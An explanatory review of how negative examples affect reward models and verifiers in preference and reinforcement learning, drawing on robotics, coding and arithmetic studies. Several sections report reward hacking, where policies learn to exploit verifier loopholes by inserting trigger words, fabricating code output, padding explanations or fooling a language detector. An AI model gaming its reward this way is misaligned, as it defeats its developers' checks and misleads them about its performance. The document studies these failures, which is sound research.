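# Negative examples in preference and reward-model training: do failed and unsafe trajectories improve alignment and reduce false positives?

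## What a negative example is and how a reward model goes wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another AI system, called the policy, which may be a robot controller, a coding agent or a chatbot. The reward model takes in a trajectory, also called a rollout, and returns a number. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, such as a video of a robot arm, an agent's list of commands or a written answer. Researchers often call a reward model a verifier when it judges only success or correctness.

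Developers need such models because much of what people want from a policy is hard to write as a rule. A short program can check the answer to a sum, but nobody has one that can tell a neatly folded napkin from one that the robot tore while folding it. So people label or compare a sample of attempts, and the reward model extends those judgements to attempts nobody has looked at.

The sample can consist of good behaviour alone, or it can include negative examples, which are attempts labelled as failed, unsafe or worse than an alternative, for instance. Chat data contain many bad answers because a language model produces them easily. Robot data contain few, because failures take up robot time and sometimes destroy the robot, and teams that train by imitation filter them out. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that this shortage makes robot reward models over-optimistic and that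 the field should collect and share more examples of bad behaviour. It is an empirical question whether that helps and how much acceptable behaviour a reward model then marks down by mistake.

### What people use the scores for

In reinforcement learning, the policy makes attempts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In simplified notation, Tian and colleagues write the goal as

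$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R_\theta(\tau; c)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\tau$ for a trajectory, $c$ for the task instruction and $R_\theta$ for the reward model. The user's wishes enter this expression only through $R_\theta$. If $R_\theta$ gives a high score to a spilled drink, spilling becomes part of the goal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual safeguard for language models, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

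A reward model can also help choose among a policy's outputs without changing the policy. The policy produces several candidates, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the best, so only the top of the ranking matters. In evaluation, researchers score a batch of attempts to estimate how often a policy succeeds, so the scores themselves have to be accurate as well as in the right order.

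### Three training signals, and DPO

The most common signal for chat models is a preference pair. A person reads two responses to the same prompt $x$ and marks one as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the person prefers the first. Training then minimises

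$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore has no natural score above which an answer is acceptable.

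Binary classification supplies one. Each trajectory carries its own label $s$, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model outputs a probability of success $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\big[\, s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) trains a verifier for coding agents this way. The verifier takes in the agent's whole trajectory and answers YES or NO to whether the agent fixed the software issue. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The labels come from running the project's tests on the agent's code.

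Robot researchers often want a score for every moment of an attempt, and for that they use regression on progress. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, assume that a successful demonstration of $T$ frames advances steadily, so that frame $t$ deserves the score $t/T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_\theta(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

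Here $o_{1:t}$ is the video up to frame $t$ and $z$ is the instruction. The second sum pushes the score of a video from an unrelated task towards zero. The straight line from 0 to 1 suits a successful demonstration but fits a failure poorly, because a robot that lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again has no obvious progress curve. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) therefore trains one model on progress, success and preference together, so that a failed video can serve as the rejected half of a pair even when nobody has given it a progress score.

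Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses preference pairs but trains no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy itself into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to that copy. Each logarithm serves as a score that measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. Minimising the loss raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. A bad label in DPO therefore affects the policy directly, with no separate reward model that a developer could test first.

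### Kinds of negative example

Negative examples vary widely. One kind is the natural failure, a real policy's unsuccessful attempt at a task, such as a robot gripper missing an object or an agent writing code that breaks the tests. Natural failures show the mistakes that policies actually make, but collecting them requires running the policy, which is slow on a physical robot.

A synthetic negative comes from altering or relabelling a success, or from scripting a failure in simulation. Zhang and colleagues play part of a successful video backwards, so that a clip of a robot reaching for a cup and grasping it appears to show the robot grasping the cup and then dropping it. They lower the target score with each frame of the reversed part. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two other methods, cutting a success short and pairing a video with an instruction it does not fulfil. Synthetic negatives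 take almost no effort to make, but Tian and colleagues object that a doctored success cannot reproduce the failures of a robot that reacts, moment by moment, to the consequences of its own errors.

Hard negatives closely resemble successes. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) lists several for the task of putting a cube into a container: a cube beside the container, a cube still in the gripper above it, the wrong object inside it, and a cube released too early. Hard negatives can be natural or synthetic. A successful video cut off just before the gripper opens is a synthetic one.

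Unsafe behaviour needs separate treatment because an unsafe attempt can still complete the task. A robot may carry an object to the right place but topple a bowl on the way. A label that records only task success marks that attempt as a 1 and omits the toppled bowl. Similarly, a chatbot can answer a dangerous request clearly and accurately, which completes the task but is unsafe.

The rejected response in a preference pair may not be bad. One summary is labelled chosen and the other rejected whether both are good or both are terrible. The Bradley-Terry loss treats these two kinds of pair alike because it depends only on the difference in scores. A large preference dataset can therefore be half "negative" by construction and still contain few examples of behaviour anyone would want to forbid.

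### Two errors with confusing names

A reward model produces a false positive when it scores bad behaviour as good, and a false negative when it scores acceptable behaviour as bad.

Research on failure detection often reverses the meanings of "positive" and "negative". A failure detector is built to flag failures, so a failure is its "positive". In *SAFE* (2025), a detector that uses a robot policy's internal features, a failed rollout is labeled 1, and a "false positive" is an alarm during a successful rollout. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention.

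| What happened | Name in reward modelling | Name in failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| A failure passed as good | False positive | False negative, or missed detection |
| A success scored as bad | False negative | False positive, or false alarm |

A low "false-positive rate" for a failure detector therefore means that the detector seldom interrupts good work. The rate does not measure how many failures the detector misses.

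### Why successes alone cannot calibrate a success classifier

If every training example is a success, then $s = 1$ throughout and the second term of the classification loss vanishes, leaving $-\log p$. This loss reaches its minimum of zero when $p = 1$ for every input, so a model that always predicts "success" fits the data perfectly. Better models also fit the data, but nothing in the data distinguishes them from the constant model, which would also get a perfect score on a test containing only successes.

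A reward model could use uncertainty estimates to lower its score whenever an attempt looks unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues consider this and object that a false-positive rate refers to bad outcomes, which a success-only dataset lacks. Their objection seems right as far as calibration goes. Unfamiliarity is a usable warning sign, but without failures nobody can tell how often the warning is correct.

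Demonstrations do contain some contrast. Liang and colleagues label the last frame of a demonstration as success and all earlier frames as not yet successful, so a model cannot fit the labels by always giving the same answer. But an unfinished success is not a failed attempt. Progress labels allow a different shortcut, because a model can match the target $t/T$ just by counting frames. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues marked the position of only the first frame. They also warn that a model trained only on demonstrations may give high scores to failures it sees later.

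Schaffer and colleagues propose a robot reward built only from successful demonstrations. They would store the final camera images of these demonstrations, compressed by the robot's own vision system, and score a new attempt by its distance to the nearest stored examples. Held-out successes would set the pass mark. If 95% of them pass, the expected false-negative rate is 5%. The false-positive rate remains unknown, because a cube beside the container may look almost the same as a cube inside it, so they reserve failures and near misses for measuring it. They have not yet reported results for the reward.

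The guarantee in *SAFE* has the same asymmetry. The detector trains on successes and failures, but its alarm threshold is set using successes alone, and the guarantee covers only false alarms. To bound missed failures as well, Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate their threshold on failed rollouts too. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs on simulated tasks, depending on how strict the target was, their procedure found no threshold that could support both bounds. In the remaining runs, both bounds held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm bound held in 40–86% of those runs and the detection bound in 57–90%.

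Negative examples are not enough if they differ from the positives in the wrong respects. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the reward model ArmoRM on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It scored the rejected answer higher in 231 of 2,968 pairs (8%). The researchers then added a request for a confidence rating to each prompt, and appended a rating of 7 to 10 to every rejected answer and 0 to 3 to every chosen one, without changing the answers. ArmoRM now scored the rejected answer higher in 1,754 of 2,952 pairs (59%). Chosen and rejected answers in ordinary preference data tend to differ clearly in length, tone and correctness, but they rarely include stated confidence, so training had done little to teach the model to penalize unjustified confidence.

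Their remedy was a set of tailored negatives. They marked a bad answer with high confidence as worse than the same answer with low confidence, and a good answer with low confidence as worse than the same answer with high confidence. In a second reward model, this cut wrong choices on the swapped-confidence test from 52% to 31%, while errors on the ordinary pairs barely changed (17% before, 18% after). But for good answers, the share of comparisons in which the confident version correctly won fell from 97% to 64%.

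### Measuring the errors

The false-positive and false-negative rates both depend on a pass mark, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn success scores above a randomly drawn failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved the selection of the best solution by almost the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%, but whose AUCs differed by 0.095. Selecting the best solution tests only the top of the ranking, and the verifier with the lower AUC mixed up successes and failures further down.

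AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure their calibration. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a monotonic transformation preserves the ranking but changes the calibration. For example, squaring scores between 0 and 1 keeps their order but turns 0.9 into 0.81. This matters in practice. In *RRC* (2026), generative reward models, which express their judgement in text, ranked answers much better than ordinary scoring models trained on the same preferences, but brought only marginal gains when their scores were used as rewards.

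Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to 90% success. The formula in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by score and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b_m) - \text{conf}(b_m)\big|$$

For a success classifier, $\text{conf}(b_m)$ is the mean predicted probability in bin $m$ and $\text{acc}(b_m)$ is the share of those attempts that succeeded. ECE depends heavily on the test set. The model that always answers "success" with probability 1 has an ECE of 0 on successes alone and 0.8 on a set where one attempt in five succeeds. Because ECE is an average, it can also be low when the most important bin is badly calibrated. Suppose 950 attempts score 0.05 and 5% of them succeed, while 50 score 0.9 and 60% of them succeed. The ECE is only 0.015, yet two in five of the attempts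 that would earn a high reward are failures. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses ECE as its main measure but also defines the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.3.

When the true score is a grade rather than a yes or no, researchers report mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and true scores, whether the predictions are too high or too low. On a five-point scale, giving a 4 to an attempt that deserves a 2 adds as much error as giving a 2 to one that deserves a 4, so MAE can fall without a drop in false positives.

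Rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Robot researchers often compute it between the predicted scores and the order of frames in an expert's video, and call the result Value-Order Correlation. The frame-counting model described above would score 1. Tian and colleagues criticise the measure because it often misses how the robot carries out the task, such as whether it topples the bowl. They compare whole attempts against human rankings instead.

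### A worked example

Take 1,000 attempts, of which 200 succeed and 800 fail, and three reward models that pass or reject each attempt.

| Reward model | Successes passed | Failures passed | Good share of rewarded attempts | Successes left unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 190 (95%) | 120 (15%) | 61% | 10 |
| Sharper | 190 (95%) | 40 (5%) | 83% | 10 |
| Stricter | 160 (80%) | 40 (5%) | 80% | 40 |

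The lenient model looks respectable by its rates, yet nearly two in five of its rewards go to failures, because failures outnumber successes four to one. With success rate $\pi$, pass rate $a$ for successes and pass rate $b$ for failures, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{rewarded}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}$$

Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula with success and failure swapped to calculate how likely an alarm is to mark a real failure. The share of rewards that go to good attempts depends heavily on the success rate. If half of all attempts succeed, 86% of the lenient model's rewards go to good attempts, but if only 5% succeed, 25% do. The same reward model is therefore far less reliable for a policy that has barely begun to learn.

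If these models were used for evaluation, the estimated success rate would be 31% with the lenient model and 23% with the sharper one, against a true rate of 20%. The stricter model's estimate would be exactly 20%, but only because its 40 false positives cancel out its 40 false negatives.

Raising the lenient model's pass mark can remove false positives, but it can never recover successes the model already rejects, and it will usually cause the model to reject more. Matching the sharper model's figures requires distinguishing successes from failures more accurately, which negative examples are supposed to teach. The false-positive rate will also fall if a reward model just becomes more likely to reject every attempt, good or bad, and only its pass rate on good attempts will reveal this.

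## What false positives and false negatives do to the model being trained

A developer can't predict from error rates alone what a policy will learn from wrong rewards. To find out, researchers pick a task with known answers, such as arithmetic, deliberately add errors to the answer checker and train a language model with it. They can then use the original checker to compare the rewards the policy received with the answers it got right. The researchers choose the errors in these experiments, whereas a learned reward model's errors come from its training data and may be of several kinds at once.

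Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same question, the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the two get an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, because the verifier either passed or failed them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

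### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, regardless of what the answer looks like. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the sign of the gap $J$ determines the average direction of learning. While $J$ is above zero, correct answers still become more likely, but more slowly.

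*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tests this on Python problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 12.8% of them before training. Training with an exact verifier raised accuracy to 20.8%. A verifier that randomly rejected 70% of correct programs and made no other errors ($J = 0.3$) still raised it to 16.0%. When the false positive and false negative rates added up to 1.1 ($J = -0.1$), accuracy fell to 0.2%, because the verifier rewarded wrong programs more often than correct ones.

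Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran a smaller test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training with an exact verifier raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of the verdicts flipped at random, the model reached 42.1% in one run and 45.9% in another, or 91% and 106% of the gain from the exact verifier. Hou ran the exact verifier only once, so the effect of the flips is too small to detect here. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain, but these were measured partway through training and on a different set of questions.

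Hou also tried a verifier that checked only whether an answer had the required tags. The two runs reached 26.0% and 22.5%, or 30% and 16% of the gain. The model already used the tags in 94% of its answers before training, so this verifier passed nearly every answer, right or wrong. Random flips largely average out over thousands of answers because they favour no particular habit, but the format check made the same mistake every time by passing wrong answers that had the tags.

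Random errors do more harm when the verifier picks the best of several answers. Choosing among 32 answers per question, Hou's exact verifier picked a correct one for 77% of questions, while the verifier with 10% of its verdicts flipped did so for 53%. On average, about 25 of the 32 answers were wrong, so a verifier with a 10% flip rate accepts two or three wrong answers and may pick one of them.

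The tolerance for flipped verdicts also depends on whether the errors affect whole groups or individual attempts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the verdicts of whole groups at rates up to 20%, and the score on Python problems fell by less than one point. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, but the unflipped groups outweigh the reversed ones. Flipping 10% of attempts individually, which scrambles the order within a group, lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863.

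### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the content of the question or answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each run, they corrupted an exact verifier with one rule. The table gives the percentage of new sums each model solved on a single try after training.

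| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
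| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers with the LaTeX marker, the models stopped using it and then improved as usual.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. Under the rule that accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50 of 500, so the advantages shrank towards zero and learning stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The "Certainly" rule also produced a plateau, because the models could put the word in front of otherwise sound working. The "Python" rule caused a collapse, because the reward trained the models to write Python-like code and make up its output instead of doing the sum.

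To predict which triggers cause a collapse, the researchers calculated how good the answers containing each trigger were on average. They call this number the conditional advantage of the trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that the answer $y$ would get from the exact verifier. A negative conditional advantage means that answers with the trigger are worse than average. They then trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training and had a negative conditional advantage. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its prompt over and over, and the true reward ended at 0.02. "To the result" was about as common but tended to appear in good answers, and that run levelled off at 0.68. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional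 advantage, but it was rarer (5.9%). The policy drifted away from the phrase before learning to exploit the reward for it, and the run ended at 0.89.

A verifier's error rate before training therefore poorly predicted the outcome of training. In one test, the range of near misses that the verifier accepted was halved to include only those on one side of the true answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training produced worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. The outcome also depends on the policy. The "python" rule had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word.

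The study's most extreme false-negative rule marked every English answer wrong. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved, though later than usual. OLMo kept writing in English and added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Measured by arithmetic score, the rule only delayed Qwen's learning, but someone who asked in English might not want an answer in Chinese. Even false negatives can therefore teach a policy an unwanted habit when it can find a way around the rule that causes them.

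When the exact verifier was used on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

### Lenient verifiers and padded explanations

The triggers in those experiments are artificial. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, instead used shortcuts that developers might plausibly take. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to cite the features that led an access-control program to allow or block a request. Each request had ten features, few enough for a program to work out exactly which ones mattered. The true score rewarded citing those features and penalised citing others.

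The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps against each of seven degraded verifiers and also scored every attempt with the exact verifier. The true score started at 0.731. In the table, true scores come from 96 held-out cases after training, and proxy scores are those the degraded verifier gave during training. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score | Proxy score | Steps with no signal |
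|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only: no penalty for extra features | 0.692 | 1.000 | 75 |
| Outcome only: is "allow" or "block" right? | 0.714 | 1.000 | 137 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0.814 | 0 |
| Noise: 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 | 0 |
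| Noise: 30% | 0.641 | 0.456 | 0 |
| Coarse: confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.961, 0.975 | 9, 12 |
| Stale: works from a program with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 1.000 | 26 |

Citing every feature always satisfies the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, and the policy learned to exploit this. Under the sufficiency verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, while it fell to about four under the exact verifier.

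The outcome-only verifier failed differently. It checked only the decision, so it rewarded correct decisions even when the explanations were poor. Soon every attempt named the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps.

The stale verifier scored explanations far too low but did no measurable harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. GRPO depends on that ranking, so a badly calibrated reward model can still train a policy well if it ranks outputs correctly. The judge's proxy score was too high, but the judge also ranked explanations well, and its run ended with the same performance as the exact verifier's run.

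Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. For the same amount of misranking that reached the policy, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that scored too low. The ratio was 3.2 in a second implementation, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the evidence that scoring too high does more damage is stronger than the evidence for how much more. The sufficiency verifier did worse than the exact one in all ten replication runs, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Verifiers that score too low aren't safe either, since 15% noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency loophole.

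### Which error costs more

Random false positives and random false negatives differ only modestly in how much they harm the model, and which is worse varies. In *Rate or Fate?*, accepting 70% of wrong programs left the model at 14.6%, compared with 16.0% for rejecting 70% of correct ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also reports more harm from false positives. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and the average over six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 46.8 with 10% false positives and to 47.8 with 10% false negatives. But Egashira's OLMo model lost more from random false negatives, and Arunkumar and colleagues cite a GSM8K experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues with the same result.

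False negatives do the most harm when successes are rare. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 7.7% of groups of eight answers contain a success. If the verifier rejects half of the successes, only 3.9% of groups contain one it accepts, so the policy gets about half as many chances to learn. Real verifiers may reject more correct answers on hard problems, where successes are rare. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

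False positives do the most damage when the policy can find the error and repeat it. Robots can also amplify a single false positive this way, as the wrong-drawer experiments described later show. False positives do less damage when the policy cannot exploit the error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studies coding tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. Those tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2.

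Reinforcement learning matters here because it trains the policy on its own rewarded behaviour. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, instead fine-tuned a vision-language model on a fixed set of answers, up to 30% of which were right but had faulty reasoning. The model's score fell from 63.1 to 61.3 on one visual maths benchmark and barely changed on a perception benchmark.

How strict a reward model should be depends partly on whether its errors are random. In the earlier example, the lenient model has a $J$ of 0.80 and the stricter one 0.75. If their errors were random, the stricter model would have no clear advantage as a training signal, even though it passes only a third as many failures. But if the lenient model's false positives share a feature that the policy can reproduce, its false-positive rate could climb towards 100% during training, and the stricter model would be much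 safer. It makes sense to accept some false negatives to stop the policy from exploiting such a feature, provided that enough good attempts still earn a reward. Raising the pass mark for all attempts is a cruder remedy, and in a chat model it could encourage over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Developers can't close a loophole without knowing that it exists, and they can't learn this from the training reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that what a developer can observe during this kind of training is in general insufficient to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness, which produces labelled failures. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li used such failures to retrain a language-model judge, by searching for short strings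 that it wrongly accepted and fine-tuning it on them. Average false positives during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed did so again. However, a new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

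## Showing a robot reward model videos of real failures

Li could find a language-model judge's mistakes with an automated search, but finding a robot reward model's mistakes takes robots and people to watch and score them. Tian and colleagues used a public collection of such scores to check whether three robot reward models over-reward bad behaviour, and then to test whether one of them improved when its prompt included real failures.

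### Human scores and reward-model scores

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven universities that test robot policies on the same type of arm. An evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for the most progress it made, separately marks which attempt was better, and writes a short reason.

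Tian and colleagues sorted 723 of these tasks, each with two to six attempts, into seven types. Pick-and-place accounts for 427. The rest are opening or closing things (72), reorienting objects (68), stacking (47), using a tool (47), pushing or pulling (32) and pouring (30).

Each of the three reward models does without real failures in a different way. ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them. Dopamine is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, fine-tuned to predict progress. Generative Value Learning (GVL) is a way of prompting an off-the-shelf vision-language model, in this case GPT-5.

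Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that a model shown video frames in order gave steadily rising progress estimates whatever the robot did. Their method, GVL, therefore shuffles the frames before asking the model how complete the task is in each one. Only the first frame stays in place, because many robot videos are just as plausible backwards. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a reward between 0 and 100 instead of a progress estimate, and instructed it to give low rewards for undesired or unsafe behaviour.

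They then added up each attempt's rewards and compared the totals with the human scores. For a task $c$, let $P_c$ be the set of pairs of attempts with different human scores, $y^i$ the human score of attempt $i$ and $\hat{y}^i$ its total reward. The disagreement $D_c$ and the overall ordering accuracy $A$ are

$$D_c = \frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_c}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(y^i-y^j)\neq \operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}^i-\hat{y}^j)\big], \qquad A = 1-\frac{\sum_c |P_c|\,D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

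Suppose an evaluator scores three attempts 100, 60 and 20, and the reward model's totals are 900, 950 and 300. The reward model puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order, so $D_c$ is 1/3. $A$ is the share of all pairs, across tasks, that the reward model puts in the right order. Random guessing gives an $A$ of 0.5.

### Signs of over-rewarding

The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 on pick-and-place. It fell to the low or middle 0.6s on reorienting and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 on tool use, which is not far above guessing.

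Tian and colleagues describe two videos in which reward models gave high or rising rewards to failed robot attempts. In one, from their own lab, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In the other, a robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate. Nuts landed beside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. They conclude that the models rely on signs of progress that usually accompany success, such as a hand reaching the lid, because their training included too few attempts that show these signs but still fail.

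The videos show over-rewarding directly, but there are only two. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of over-rewarding than they look, because a reward model can rank a pair of attempts wrongly by scoring the bad one too high or the good one too low. *RoboReward* describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, making both errors: it gave 5 out of 5 when a toy monkey was still hanging above its towel, and 2 out of 5 when the robot had opened a drawer as instructed.

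Adding up the rewards can rank a failure above a success even when the reward model detects the failure immediately. Suppose a robot quickly earns a reward of 80, stays there for eight frames and then drops the object, so its rewards are 0, 40, eight 80s and a final 0. Its total is 680, while a slow success that climbs from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 totals only 550.

The human scores also don't fit the argument, which is about pairs of attempts that differ only in care or safety. Tian and colleagues rank attempts by the 0–100 score, which measures progress, so an attempt that topples a bowl on the way to finishing can still earn 100. Evaluators could register such objections in a separate preference, which Atreya and colleagues found disagreed with the scores in 11% of comparisons, including cases where the scores were tied. In one session both policies finished the task, but the evaluator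 preferred the one that did it on the first try, because the other had dropped the mouse and had to pick it up again. $P_c$ excludes tied pairs like this one. If the evaluators followed their instructions, it therefore leaves out many of the pairs that differ only in care or safety.

Some of the drop on tool use may just reflect closer scores. Atreya and colleagues report that policies often managed only partial motions on such tasks, or froze. The formula counts a pair with scores of 10 and 15 the same as a pair with 0 and 100, though the closer pair is harder for anyone to order.

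### Putting failures in the prompt

In the second experiment, Tian and colleagues used only GVL, because it can learn from examples in its prompt without retraining. They tried three kinds of prompt, each adding to the one before.

The first added a short text list of typical failures for each task, such as grasping the right object but never letting go of it. A language model wrote each list by condensing the evaluators' written comments.

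The second added frames from real attempts that showed those failures. GPT-5 received them as still images, with an instruction not to assume the new attempt had failed in the same way.

The third also added a reward for every frame of a bad attempt, which Tian and colleagues call a dense reward. RoboArena has no such labels, so they made their own in four steps:

1. They took a pair of attempts for which an evaluator had marked a preference.
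2. They had GVL score both attempts ten times, at a setting that makes its answers vary.
3. They added up the rewards each time and kept a set of scores that put the two attempts in the evaluator's order.
4. They placed the worse attempt in the prompt, together with its frame-by-frame rewards from that set.

The text alone made little or no difference. Adding the frames improved accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and on pushing and pulling, where the failures tend to be obvious, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. The frames were not enough on the harder types, but the dense rewards improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. In one video, a robot drops a wiper partway through, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when its prompt included the dense rewards.

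The dense rewards helped a surprising amount, given how easy the selection step is to pass. A model that ordered each pair at random would match the evaluator at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. To match the order, the failed attempt's rewards also only have to add up to less than the other attempt's, even if they don't fall at the moment of the failure.

### From a prompt to a trained reward model

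Tian and colleagues write that exposure to bad behaviour can "reduce costly false positives", but they don't report a false-positive rate in the main text or the appendix. They also set no threshold for passing or failing an attempt. Their evidence is better ordering and a few reward curves that drop at the right time.

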